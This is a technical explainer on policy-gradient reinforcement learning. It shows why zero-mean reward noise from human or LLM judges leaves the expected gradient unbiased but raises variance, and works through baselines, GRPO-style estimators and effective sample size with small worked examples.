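# Why zero-mean reward noise leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, and what it costs

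## Policy gradients and noisy rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program produces an output, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make high rewards more likely. Policy gradient methods are one family of reinforcement learning algorithms. Engineers have applied them to game-playing programs and robot controllers, and now also use them to train large language models, where an output is a whole response to a prompt and the reward is a grade for that response. These grades contain errors. Two human raters may disagree about the same summary, a judging model may give the same response a different grade the second time, and a good decision may have a bad outcome by chance. The harm these errors do depends largely on whether they average to zero for every output. If they do, the learner's expected update is exactly what it would be with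 error-free rewards, and the errors only make individual updates vary more around it.

### The objective and its gradient

The policy is the probability distribution from which the learner draws its outputs. Write π(y) for the probability of output y. It depends on a set of adjustable parameters θ, which in a neural network are the weights. If r(y) is the reward for y, the quantity to maximise is the expected reward

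J(θ) = Σ π(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. A language model also receives a prompt, and J then averages over prompts too, but the argument is the same for each prompt and the notation leaves it out.

To climb J, the learner needs its gradient ∇J, the vector of derivatives with respect to each parameter. Nobody can compute the sum directly for a language model, because the number of possible responses is astronomical. The way round this is the score, ∇ log π(y): the gradient of the log-probability of a sampled output, or the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of y fastest. (The word has nothing to do with grades here.) Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y), the gradient of the objective turns into an average over the policy's own outputs:

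∇J(θ) = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = E[ r(y) ∇ log π(y) ].

The learner can therefore estimate the gradient from a sample. It draws an output, observes its reward, multiplies the reward by the score, and moves the parameters a small step in that direction. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this estimator REINFORCE and proved that its average update, with one learning rate for all parameters, equals the learning rate times ∇J. The update uses only the reward's value, so the learner doesn't need to know how the reward was produced.

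The score has a second useful property: its average under the policy is zero. Probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the sum of ∇π(y) over all outputs is the gradient of a constant. That leaves room for a baseline b, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before multiplying:

ĝ = (r(y) − b) ∇ log π(y).

The difference r(y) − b is the advantage. Williams required only that the baseline b not depend on the output just sampled, so b can be a running average of past rewards. His theorem applies equally to every such baseline, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. He relied on experiments for that, and in them a baseline that tracked recent rewards often made convergence much faster.

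Two terms describe how good an estimate like ĝ is. An unbiased estimator is one whose average over repeated sampling equals the quantity it estimates, here E[ĝ] = ∇J. The gradient variance measures the scatter around that average. Because ĝ is a vector, it is the sum of the variances of the coordinates. Together they make up the mean squared error:

E‖ĝ − ∇J‖² = Var[ĝ] + ‖E[ĝ] − ∇J‖².

Averaging K independent samples divides the variance by K but leaves the bias unchanged, however large K is. A trainer can therefore reduce the variance as far as the sampling budget allows.

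However, unbiasedness applies to a single step, and a run consists of many. Williams pointed to a simple two-action learner whose expected step always favours the better action. The learner settles on a single action with probability one, but there is always some chance that it settles on the worse one.

### A two-choice example

The smallest case that shows all of this has two outputs, A and B, and one parameter θ. A softmax policy turns the parameter into probabilities:

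π(A) = e^θ / (e^θ + 1), π(B) = 1 / (e^θ + 1).

At θ = 0, the learner chooses A and B with probability 0.5 each. A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. The score, which is the derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ, is 1 − π(A) for A and −π(A) for B, or +0.5 and −0.5 here.

The expected reward is π(A), so the true gradient is its derivative, π(A) π(B) = 0.25. REINFORCE estimates this gradient by sampling. Half the time the learner draws A, and the estimate is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The other half it draws B, and the estimate is 0 × (−0.5) = 0. The average is 0.25, equal to the true gradient, and the variance of a single estimate is 0.0625.

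With a baseline of 0.5, drawing A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and drawing B gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. Every sample now equals the exact gradient, so the variance is zero. A baseline will rarely remove all the variance outside a toy problem, but it can reduce the variance without changing the expected gradient.

### Where reward errors come from

Real rewards seldom equal r(y). The standard way to write this down is the additive model,

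R = r(y) + ε,

in which R is the observed reward, r(y) the true reward and ε the error. Reward noise is zero-mean when E[ε | y] = 0, that is, when the error averages to zero given the output that received the grade. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, use the same additive form for policies that act over many steps, with the stronger assumption that the errors are independent of one another and of everything the learner has done so far. Unbiasedness does not need that much. The errors may be larger for some outputs than for others, provided that each output's own errors cancel.

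Chance is the simplest source of zero-mean reward noise. Williams listed three places where randomness enters: the input, the learner's choice of output, and the reward for a given input and output. In the third case, a good advertisement may not get a click. The true reward here is defined as the output's mean payoff, so the error averages to zero.

Human raters are another source of reward noise. SummEval is a benchmark of 1,700 machine-written summaries, each graded by five crowd workers and three experts. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites the raters' agreement as measured by kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The crowd workers reached 0.49, while the experts reached 0.41 in their first round and 0.71 in their second. If a trainer sends each output to one rater picked at random and treats the average opinion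 of the whole pool as the truth, the rater's departure from that average is zero-mean noise.

Language models now do much of the grading, and the same model can grade the same material differently from one run to the next. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each over the same material with identical prompts and settings. They measured each judge's consistency across runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. An alpha of 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement. On yes-or-no questions about whether a summary was faithful to its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or calls a tie, even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

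Later figures look much better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports an alpha on MT-Bench of 0.977 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.958 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.932 for GPT-5.4. Differences in protocol and settings, not just newer models, probably explain a good part of the gap, since the small Qwen 3 8B scores 0.992 in the same comparison, above all three.

Some inconsistency in grading remains even under careful settings. At a temperature of zero, a model always chooses its most probable next word, which should remove the randomness. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested this on 15 graded cases from a Thai bar exam, with three repeats each. Claude 4.6 Opus was effectively deterministic (alpha 0.998), while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. Pass-or-fail grades are closest to the rewards in much language-model training, and for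 these *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) reports flip rates between repeats of 2.6% to 6.6%, depending on the question format. Those rates come from 2,778 test questions that happened to be evaluated twice, not from a random sample. The noise can be coarser on a 10-point scale, where *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) puts the 95% margin of error of a single grade at ±1.2 points.

The last source of noise is deliberate. Because grading costs money, a trainer may grade only a random share q of the outputs. The trainer then records r(y)/q for each graded output and 0 for the others, so the average recorded reward for an output y is q × r(y)/q = r(y). With q = 0.25, an output worth 1 is recorded as 4 a quarter of the time and as 0 otherwise. These errors are large and depend on the reward itself, but they average to zero. Dividing by a single q works only if every output has the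 same chance of being graded. If suspicious-looking outputs are checked more often, each graded reward must be divided by that output's own chance of being graded.

### Fresh errors and fixed errors

So far the true reward has been whatever the grading process gives on average. Usually the trainer cares about something else, such as whether an answer is correct or a careful reader would like it. The error then has two parts:

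R = r(y) + d(y) + ε.

Here d(y) is the gap between the average grade for y and its true reward, and ε is the difference between this particular grade and that average. ε varies between gradings of the same output, but d(y) does not. By construction, ε has mean zero for each output, so the reward noise for an output has mean zero only if d(y) = 0.

Fixed errors can mislead the learner even when they average to zero across outputs. In the two-choice example, an error of −0.6 on every A and +0.6 on every B lowers A's observed reward from 1 to 0.4 and raises B's from 0 to 0.6, so the learner moves toward B, the wrong choice.

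Grading the same response repeatedly cannot reveal an error that is the same every time. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, grade 300 responses three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. The three grades were identical for 97.3% and 92.3% of the responses, respectively, but the judges' correlations with the average grade of nine human annotators were only 0.275 and 0.340. The study is small, and its responses came from a very weak model, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, so the correlations may not carry over to stronger judges or better text. Still, they show that a judge can be almost perfectly consistent and make large errors. The same limitation applies to the repeat audit in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, which bounds random error but would not detect a stable preference for certain phrasings.

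More computation does not help with the fixed part either. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) splits the ranking error of language-model judges into variance and bias. The variance falls steadily as the judges use more computation, but some bias remains.

Whether a judge's errors vary between runs or stay fixed depends partly on how the trainer runs it. When Haldar and Hockenmaier switched off their judges' sampling, the judges did not become more accurate. Llama 3.1 matched the human labels with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each of the two labels) of 58.4%, against 59.1% for a typical sampled run and 61.4% for a majority vote over three runs. The other two judges followed the same pattern. Without sampling, each judge repeated the same errors on every run, so voting could no longer improve its accuracy.

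Part of d(y) can also be converted into ε. Many judges favour a response because of its position in the comparison. In *Reliability without Validity*, swapping the order of the two candidates changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 11.4% of MT-Bench items. If the trainer always presents the candidates in the same order, that preference is part of d(y). Shuffling the order at each grading, which *The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends, moves the difference between the two orders into ε.

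Random errors in right-or-wrong grades are zero-mean only around the grader's own average grade for an answer, not around the true reward. A correct answer has a true reward of 1, so a grader limited to 0 and 1 can err only by scoring it too low. Its average error is therefore below zero for correct answers and, by the same reasoning, above zero for wrong ones.

### The result and what it leaves open

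In a noisy version of the two-choice example, a new fair coin flip at each grading either adds 1 to the reward or subtracts 1 from it. An A then receives 2 or 0, and a B receives 1 or −1. The estimate was never negative with exact rewards and no baseline, but now, a quarter of the time, the learner draws B, observes a reward of 1 and gets an estimate of 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5, which is a step toward the worse option.

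Such steps do not shift the average. If E[ε | y] = 0 for every output y the policy can produce, and the baseline b does not depend on the sampled output, then

E[ (R − b) ∇ log π(y) ] = ∇J(θ).

Zero-mean reward noise leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. Timor and colleagues prove a version of this for policies that act over many steps. The result leaves open how many extra samples the noise requires, how much it slows convergence and how much reward is lost during training. It also leaves open when the result fails, since training systems in practice rescale, clip and reuse their rewards before the gradient step, and many graders make errors that do not average to zero.

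## Why the expected gradient does not change

The proof for a single choice takes a few lines, and the proof for many steps uses the same idea with more notation. Both show that the errors have to satisfy only a few conditions.

### A single choice

Put the observed reward R = r(y) + ε into the estimate, and the estimate splits into two parts:

(R − b) ∇ log π(y) = (r(y) − b) ∇ log π(y) + ε ∇ log π(y).

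The first part is the estimate that exact rewards would give, and its average is ∇J. The second part is the error times the score. To average it, hold the output y fixed and average over repeated gradings of that output. The score depends on y and θ but not on the grade, so it comes out of the average as a constant:

E[ ε ∇ log π(y) | y ] = E[ε | y] ∇ log π(y) = 0.

Since this is zero for every output, its average over the policy's outputs is also zero. Only the first part remains, so the expected value of the noisy estimate is still ∇J(θ).

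The two-choice example is small enough to check by listing every case. If θ = 0, there is no baseline, and each grading adds or subtracts 0.5 with equal probability, there are four equally likely cases.

| Output | Error | Observed reward | Score | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| A | −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | +0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

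The estimates sum to 1, so their average is 0.25, the true gradient. The third row is a step toward the worse option, and the fourth cancels it.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, reach the same result another way. They study bandits, which are repeated choices among fixed options with random payoffs. After each round, they estimate the mean payoff of the chosen option a as the observed payoff divided by π(a), and that of every other option as zero. Option a is chosen with probability π(a), so its estimate averages π(a) × r(a)/π(a) = r(a), the true mean. The REINFORCE update is linear in these estimates, so its average is the gradient that the true means would give. In the table, the estimate for A is 3, 1, 0 and 0, which averages 1, and the estimate for B is 0, 0, 1 and −1, which averages 0. In their setting, each option can have its own payoff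 distribution, of any shape within fixed bounds.

### The exact condition

The proof requires only that E[ε | y] = 0, so the variance and shape of the error's distribution do not affect the expected gradient. Suppose the grader marks A perfectly but adds or subtracts 3 at random when it marks B. The estimates become 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 1.5, which still average 0.25. A real grader might behave like this if long responses were harder to grade than short ones. Skewed errors also leave the expected gradient unchanged if their mean is zero. For example, an error of +0.9 one time in ten and −0.1 otherwise has mean zero, although nine grades in ten are too low.

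Errors on different samples may also be correlated. If one rater grades a whole batch and happens to be generous that day, all the errors in the batch move together. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not its terms are independent, so the expected gradient stays the same. (Correlation does matter for the variance, because shared errors do not cancel within the batch.)

This result holds only if the averages exist. A Cauchy-distributed error is symmetric around zero, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean, so the gradient estimate has no mean either.

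Zero mean is actually slightly more than the result requires. If the reward also contains the fixed error d(y), the same steps give

E[ (R − b) ∇ log π(y) ] = ∇J(θ) + E[ d(y) ∇ log π(y) ].

If d(y) is the same number c for every output, the extra term is c times the average score, which is zero. A grader who gives every response 0.3 too much, for example, does not change the expected gradient. Such an offset acts as a baseline, and it can differ between prompts because the score averages to zero for each prompt separately.

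An offset that differs between outputs can change the expected gradient. In the two-choice example, the extra term is 0.25 × (d(A) − d(B)). The fixed errors of −0.6 on A and +0.6 on B described earlier make it −0.3, so the expected gradient is −0.05 instead of the true 0.25. For a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each output, as in the bandit of Mei and colleagues, the extra term's component for output a is π(a) times the difference between d(a) and the policy's average of d. The expected gradient for such a policy is therefore unchanged exactly when every output has the same average error, whether or not that error is zero. In a neural network, where outputs share parameters, unequal average errors could cancel at some particular θ, but they might not cancel after the next update.

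Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the policy gradient in a form that makes this easier to see:

∇J(θ) = Cov( r(y), ∇ log π(y) ).

The covariance of the reward and the score is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The average score is zero, so the covariance equals the average of the product, which is the expected policy gradient. Adding an error to the reward changes this covariance only if the error covaries with the score. An error with the same mean for every output, such as a constant, does not covary with the score, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

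The same result holds in linear regression, where the slope is the covariance of the explanatory variable and the outcome, divided by the variance of the explanatory variable. If the outcome contains random measurement error with mean zero at each value of the explanatory variable, the estimated slope is less precise but still unbiased. A constant error in the outcome moves only the intercept. In policy gradients, the score corresponds to the explanatory variable and the reward to the outcome. Regressing the four observed rewards in the table on their scores gives a slope of 1, the same as with exact rewards. The parallel does not extend to random error in the explanatory variable. Such error biases a regression slope toward zero because it inflates the variance in the denominator, whereas the policy gradient is the covariance alone, with no denominator.

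### Policies that act over many steps

A robot or a game-playing program acts many times before a run ends. At step t it is in a state s_t, takes an action a_t and observes a reward R_t = r(s_t, a_t) + ε_t. The sequence of states and actions over all H steps is the trajectory τ. An action can affect only the rewards from its own step onward, so the usual estimator multiplies each step's score by the sum of those rewards:

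Ĝ_t = R_t + γ R_{t+1} + γ² R_{t+2} + … + γ^(H−1−t) R_{H−1},

ĝ = Σ Ĝ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), summed over t = 0, …, H−1.

Here γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Timor and colleagues split this estimator just as in the single-step case. The noisy sum Ĝ_t equals the exact sum G_t plus N_t, the discounted sum of the errors from step t onward. Now hold the whole trajectory fixed. Every score becomes a constant, and only the errors remain random. If each error averages to zero given the trajectory, then

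E[N_t | τ] = E[ε_t | τ] + γ E[ε_{t+1} | τ] + … = 0,

and therefore

E[ĝ | τ] = Σ G_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t).

The right-hand side is the gradient estimate computed from exact rewards on the same trajectory. The equality still holds after taking the expectation over trajectories, and after averaging K trajectories into one update.

Their theorem assumes that the errors are independent, identically distributed and of finite variance, but this assumption matters only in the other half of the proof, which bounds the variance that the noise adds. The errors at different steps can depend on one another in any way without changing the expected gradient. For example, a single coin flip could decide whether to add 0.5 to every reward in a trajectory or subtract 0.5 from every one, and the expected gradient would stay the same.

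The theorem also equates the estimator's average with the gradient of the expected discounted reward. This holds if γ = 1 or if the trainer multiplies each term of ĝ by γ^t. Otherwise, the estimator has a somewhat different target even with perfect rewards, because it gives a reward at step t′ weight γ^(t′−t) when multiplying the score of step t, while the objective gives that reward weight γ^t′. Zero-mean noise leaves the estimator's average unchanged in either case.

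Requiring the error to average to zero given the whole trajectory can be too strict. Suppose an agent sees its grade after a first attempt and tries again whenever the grade is low. The errors on first attempts average to zero overall, but they average below zero among trajectories that contain a second attempt, because a negative error makes a second attempt more likely. So E[ε_t | τ] is no longer zero. The expected gradient still does not change, because the estimator multiplies each error only by scores from its own step or earlier ones. The error therefore only needs to average to zero given the states and actions up to its own step, and a zero-mean error that is independent of that history, as the theorem assumes, meets this condition.

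Some implementations multiply every score by the total reward of the trajectory, which pairs errors with later scores as well. Those terms also average to zero. An earlier error is already fixed when the agent draws a later action, so it acts as a baseline, and the new action's score averages to zero whatever the error is.

Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the expected gradient for a single choice, but it can over many steps. If every run has the same number of steps, adding c to each reward adds the same total to every trajectory and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If the agent's actions determine when the run ends, the offset adds c times the number of steps, so a positive c rewards the agent for prolonging the run.

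Generating a response with a language model can be treated as many steps or as one. In Han and Hu's formulation, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the reward is zero until the response ends. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the token scores add up to the score of the whole response. Without discounting, every token's score multiplies the same final reward R. The sum over steps therefore equals R ∇ log π(y), and the single-step proof applies directly, with one error per response.

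### Baselines computed from noisy rewards

A baseline computed from observed rewards also contains their errors, but Han and Hu allow the baseline to be random as long as it is independent of the sampled output given the prompt.

The leave-one-out baseline meets this condition by construction. The trainer draws G outputs y_1, …, y_G to the same prompt, independently, and subtracts from each reward the mean of the other G − 1:

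b_i = (1/(G−1)) Σ R_j, summed over all j except i.

*ARMS* (2021), a paper on gradient estimators for binary variables, credits the idea to Salimans and Knowles (2014) and Kool and colleagues (2019). The technique requires several outputs per prompt, which is already common practice in language-model training, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

Subtracting b_i leaves the mean unchanged because b_i is a constant once the other outputs and their grades, errors included, are held fixed. The average of b_i ∇ log π(y_i) over the draws of y_i is then that constant times zero. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this argument and concludes that a baseline can depend on the other samples in any way. A median or a maximum would work as well as a mean. The paper's baseline is the reward the whole group would have earned with one response deleted.

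In the two-choice example with G = 2, the estimate is half the difference in rewards times the difference in scores. If both outputs are A or both are B, the scores are equal and the estimate is zero, whatever the grading errors. If the learner draws one of each, the scores differ by 1 and the rewards differ by 1 plus the difference between the two errors. With errors of ±0.5, the estimate is then 1, 0.5, 0.5 or 0, with mean 0.5. Mixed pairs come up half the time, so the overall average is 0.25.

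Many trainers subtract the mean of the whole group, R̄, from every reward. This looks like a violation, since R̄ contains R_i and so depends on y_i. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show in two lines that it hardly matters. The group's total reward is R_i + (G−1) b_i. Dividing by G gives R̄, and subtracting that from R_i leaves

R_i − R̄ = (1 − 1/G) (R_i − b_i).

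This identity relates the observed rewards, so it holds for every sample, whatever errors they contain. Using the group mean therefore multiplies the leave-one-out estimate by 1 − 1/G without changing its direction. In the example with G = 2, the average falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

*Dr. Kernel* (2026), a paper on training models to write code for graphics processors over several turns, derives the same factor from expectations. On average, the score of output i times another output's reward is zero, so only the R_i/G term in R̄ contributes, and subtracting R̄ removes 1/G of the gradient. With eight outputs the factor is 0.875, and a slightly larger learning rate compensates. Dr. GRPO uses this estimator. It is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, but it does not divide by the group's standard deviation as GRPO does. Han and Hu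 therefore call it practically equivalent to the leave-one-out method. This holds when all groups are the same size. If some prompts have two outputs and others sixteen, the factors are 0.5 and about 0.94, and the small groups lose weight relative to the large ones.

With a leave-one-out baseline, the error in each grade must average to zero given all the responses in the group, not just the response being graded. This condition can fail when a judge compares responses side by side. Suppose the judge marks a response down whenever the other response in the pair is long. Each response's grade may still be right on average, because it is sometimes paired with a long response and sometimes with a short one. But the baseline for a long response is the grade of the other response, which the judge has marked down. Long responses therefore get inflated advantages, and the policy shifts toward longer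 responses. Grading each response separately avoids the problem.

### Rewards unrelated to the output

The limiting case is a reward that carries no information about the output, such as a fresh coin flip that pays 1 or 0. The average reward is then the same number c for every output, and the expected gradient is

E[ (R − b) ∇ log π(y) ] = (c − b) E[ ∇ log π(y) ] = 0.

If every output earns c on average, the expected gradient is exactly zero for any policy and any admissible baseline. The objective J(θ) equals c for all θ, so changing θ cannot improve it. In the two-choice example at θ = 0, the coin-flip estimates are 0.5, 0, −0.5 and 0, which average to zero.

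Individual updates are still not zero. Even a constant reward changes the parameters of a learner that has no baseline. *Cord* (2026), a paper on language models that generate text by filling in masked words, calculates the size of this effect for actions drawn from a normal distribution with n coordinates and standard deviation σ. If every reward equals c, the K-sample estimate of the gradient with respect to the distribution's mean has an expected value of zero, but its expected squared length is c²n/(Kσ²). The leave-one-out baseline removes this movement because it makes all the advantages zero. With coin-flip rewards it removes only some of the movement, since the flips within a group usually differ. The parameters then follow a random walk without drift, so a run that starts at θ = 0 can move far toward A or B, with equal probability.

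The prediction depends on the reward having the same mean for every output, which is not true of some rewards that look random. If the trainer flips one coin per distinct response and reuses the result whenever that response is graded again, the errors are fixed, and the learner will move toward the responses that happened to get the higher reward. If the coin flip applies only to responses in the required format and all others get 0, correctly formatted responses average 0.5 and the learner moves toward the format. With a fresh flip for every response, the plain estimator's updates have no consistent direction, so if a language model improves consistently across repeated runs on such rewards, the improvement must come from some other part of the training procedure.

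## How much variance the noise adds and how many samples it costs

Zero-mean noise increases the variance of individual updates, so a trainer has to average over more samples to be as precise as it would be with exact rewards. The number of extra samples depends on the size of the errors and the scores they multiply.

### The variance added to each sample

The two parts of a noisy estimate, the exact estimate and the error times the score, are uncorrelated because the error averages to zero for every output. Their variances therefore add:

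Var[ĝ] = V0 + Vnoise, where Vnoise = E[ σ²(y) ‖∇ log π(y)‖² ].

V0 is the gradient variance with exact rewards, and σ²(y) is the variance of the reward error on output y. If this error variance is the same for all outputs, Vnoise is σ² times the mean squared score.

In the two-choice example at θ = 0, the score is +0.5 or −0.5, so the mean squared score is 0.25. Without a baseline, the noise-free gradient variance V0 is 0.0625. Reward errors of ±0.5 have variance 0.25, so they add 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 and double the gradient variance to 0.125. Errors of ±1 have variance 1, so they add 0.25 to V0, for a total of 0.3125.

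A baseline of 0.5 reduces V0 to zero but leaves Vnoise unchanged. With errors of ±0.5, the estimate is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, whichever option the learner draws, so its variance is 0.0625. A baseline can correct for the average reward, but not for an error that arises only when the grader marks the output.

The best baseline is also the same with and without noise. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, give the baseline with the lowest gradient variance as

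b* = E[ R ‖∇ log π(y)‖² ] / E‖∇ log π(y)‖²,

an average of the rewards that gives more weight to outputs with large scores. Zero-mean errors drop out of this average. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, and using b instead of b* adds (b − b*)² times the mean squared score. That is the same form as Vnoise, so a baseline that is off by 0.5 costs exactly as much as noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the example b* is 0.5, and leaving out the baseline adds the same 0.0625 as errors of ±0.5.

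If some outputs are harder to grade than others, noise on rare outputs adds the most variance per grade, because rare outputs have large scores. If the learner chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, the score is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. Errors of ±1 then add 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to the variance through A and 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 through B, so B accounts for nine tenths of the added variance even though the learner chooses it only one time in ten.

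### Errors shared between outputs

With a fixed baseline, an error shared by a whole batch adds the same variance as independent errors. For K independently drawn outputs, the added variance in both cases is σ² times the mean squared score, divided by K. The shared error does not average out, but it multiplies the batch's average score, and the scores do average out.

A baseline computed from the other outputs to the same prompt removes a shared error completely, because the error is in both the reward and the baseline. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives that in GRPO, after the trainer subtracts the group mean, the judge's error ξ_j on response j becomes ξ_j minus the group's average error. An error that shifts every score in the group equally, whether it comes from the judge or the prompt, therefore adds no variance to the gradient.

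When the errors are independent, the baseline adds its own noise. With a leave-one-out baseline in a group of G outputs, the noise raises the variance by σ²/(G − 1) times the mean squared score, rather than σ²/G times. This doubles the added variance for two outputs but increases it by less than 7% for sixteen. Subtracting the mean of the whole group multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/G, so the factor 1/(G − 1) becomes (G − 1)/G². *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this same factor for the gradient variance of Dr. GRPO, and gives each further output to the prompt where it lowers the total variance most. The factor is zero for a single output, whose advantage is always zero, so minimising variance alone could leave a prompt with no learning signal. The method therefore sets a minimum number of outputs per prompt.

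A shared error is harmful when it affects some outputs and not others. Suppose a rater is equally likely to be 0.5 too generous or 0.5 too harsh toward A, and the error stays the same for the whole batch. A's reward is then 1.5 or 0.5, and the gradient estimate averages 0.375 or 0.125 instead of 0.25. This adds 0.0156 to the variance of the estimate, however many outputs the batch contains. Only using more raters, within the batch or across further batches, reduces it.

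### Policies that act over many steps

In a trajectory of H steps, each error multiplies the scores of its own step and all earlier ones. Write w_t for the score at step t, and collect the scores that multiply the error ε_t:

v_t = w_t + γ w_{t−1} + … + γ^t w_0.

The noise part of the estimate is then the sum of ε_t v_t over all steps. If the errors are independent with variance σ², the cross terms vanish and the added variance is

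Vnoise = σ² E[ ‖v_0‖² + … + ‖v_{H−1}‖² ].

Timor and colleagues reach this sum in their proof and then replace it with a simpler upper bound. Each v_t is at most 1/(1 − γ) times as long as the longest score in the trajectory, so for an average over K trajectories the noise adds at most

σ² H W² / (K (1 − γ)²),

where W² is the expected value of the largest squared score in a trajectory.

The exact sum has a simple form when γ = 1 and every score has the same mean square S. Scores at different steps are uncorrelated, because each averages to zero given everything before it. The mean square of v_t is therefore (t + 1)S, and the sum over the trajectory is

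Vnoise = σ² S H(H + 1)/2.

If the estimator multiplies every score by the full return, all H errors multiply all H scores and the added variance is σ² S H². For ten steps, that is 100 σ² S, compared with 55 σ² S if the estimator multiplies each score only by the rewards from that step onward. In a long trajectory, leaving out the earlier rewards removes nearly half the added variance without changing the expected gradient.

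The bound can be far above the true value. If the learner repeats the two-choice decision ten times at θ = 0, with errors of ±0.5 and γ = 0.99, the exact sum is about 3.2 and the bound is 6,250. Most of the gap is there because the bound allows for 1/(1 − γ) = 100 full-sized scores in v_t, which here contains at most ten. The rest is there because the bound allows all the scores to point in the same direction. The bound shows how the added variance scales with σ² and K, but it is of little use for deciding how many trajectories to collect.

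The number of independent errors also matters. When a language model receives one grade at the end of a response of H tokens, there is only one error, and it multiplies the sum of the token scores. If every token's score has the same expected squared size S, the added variance is σ² S H, which grows in proportion to the length. The coin flip described earlier adds the same error to every reward in a trajectory, so σ² S is multiplied by 1² + 2² + … + H² instead. For ten steps this multiplier is 385, compared with 55 for independent errors of the same size.

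### Effective sample size

The effective sample size expresses the added variance as a loss of data. With n noisy samples, the gradient variance is (V0 + Vnoise)/n. The number of exactly scored samples with the same variance is

n_eff = n × V0 / (V0 + Vnoise).

In the two-choice example without a baseline, dividing the gradient variance with exact rewards by the variance with noisy rewards gives 0.0625/0.125, or one half, for errors of ±0.5, and 0.0625/0.3125, or one fifth, for errors of ±1. A thousand samples with noisy rewards therefore estimate the gradient as precisely as 500 samples with exact rewards in the first case and 200 in the second.

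This share depends on the baseline as well as the noise. With errors still at ±0.5, the next table lists the number of samples needed to reduce the gradient variance to 0.001.

| Baseline | V0 | V0 + Vnoise | Effective share | Exact samples needed | Noisy samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1250 | 50% | 63 | 125 |
| 0.25 | 0.0156 | 0.0781 | 20% | 16 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0% | 1 | 63 |

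A better baseline halves the number of noisy samples needed but lowers the effective share. Noise adds about 62 samples in every row, so the baseline reduces the number of exact samples needed by a larger proportion. The effective share measures what better grading would save, so it is unsuitable for choosing a baseline.

For a language model, there is a rough rule that avoids computing scores. The variance of a single sample is usually much larger than the squared gradient. If, in addition, the baseline is close to the mean reward and the size of the score is unrelated to the reward, then V0 is about Var(r) times the mean squared score. The effective share becomes

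Var(r) / (Var(r) + σ²),

which test designers know as the reliability of a grade. Here Var(r) is the variance of the true reward among responses to the same prompt. The margin of error of ±1.2 points in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, for example, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6. If the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 1 point, about 74% of the samples remain. If the responses are more alike and the figure is 0.5 points, 41% remain.

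Equal gradient variance does not guarantee equal learning. Chung and colleagues trained a learner on three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, using baselines of b* + 1 and b* − 1, which give exactly the same gradient variance. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best option. With the lower one, some settled on the second-best, because a lower baseline makes most advantages positive and so reinforces whatever the learner draws first. The effective sample size compares gradient estimates at one policy, so it cannot predict such differences.

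### Noise relative to the gradient

What matters for an update is the size of the noise relative to the gradient. In the two-choice example, the true gradient is π(A) π(B), and the mean squared score has the same value. The noise variance divided by the squared gradient is therefore σ² / (π(A) π(B)). With errors of ±1:

| π(A) | True gradient | Vnoise | Vnoise / squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
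| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 11.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 101 |

As the policy becomes more certain, the absolute noise falls but the relative noise rises. A policy that nearly always chooses A rarely tries B, so each sample contains less information about which is better. The relative noise is the same at π(A) = 0.1 as at 0.9, so noise also slows learning when the policy mostly chooses the wrong option.

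Without a baseline, the variance under exact rewards, V0, divided by the squared gradient is π(B)/π(A), which falls from 1 at π(A) = 0.5 to 0.11 at π(A) = 0.9. Reward errors of ±0.5 cut the effective sample size to 50% of the actual one at the start, where π(A) = 0.5, and to 3.8% at π(A) = 0.9. Someone who measures early in a run how many extra samples the noise requires can therefore badly underestimate how many it will require later.

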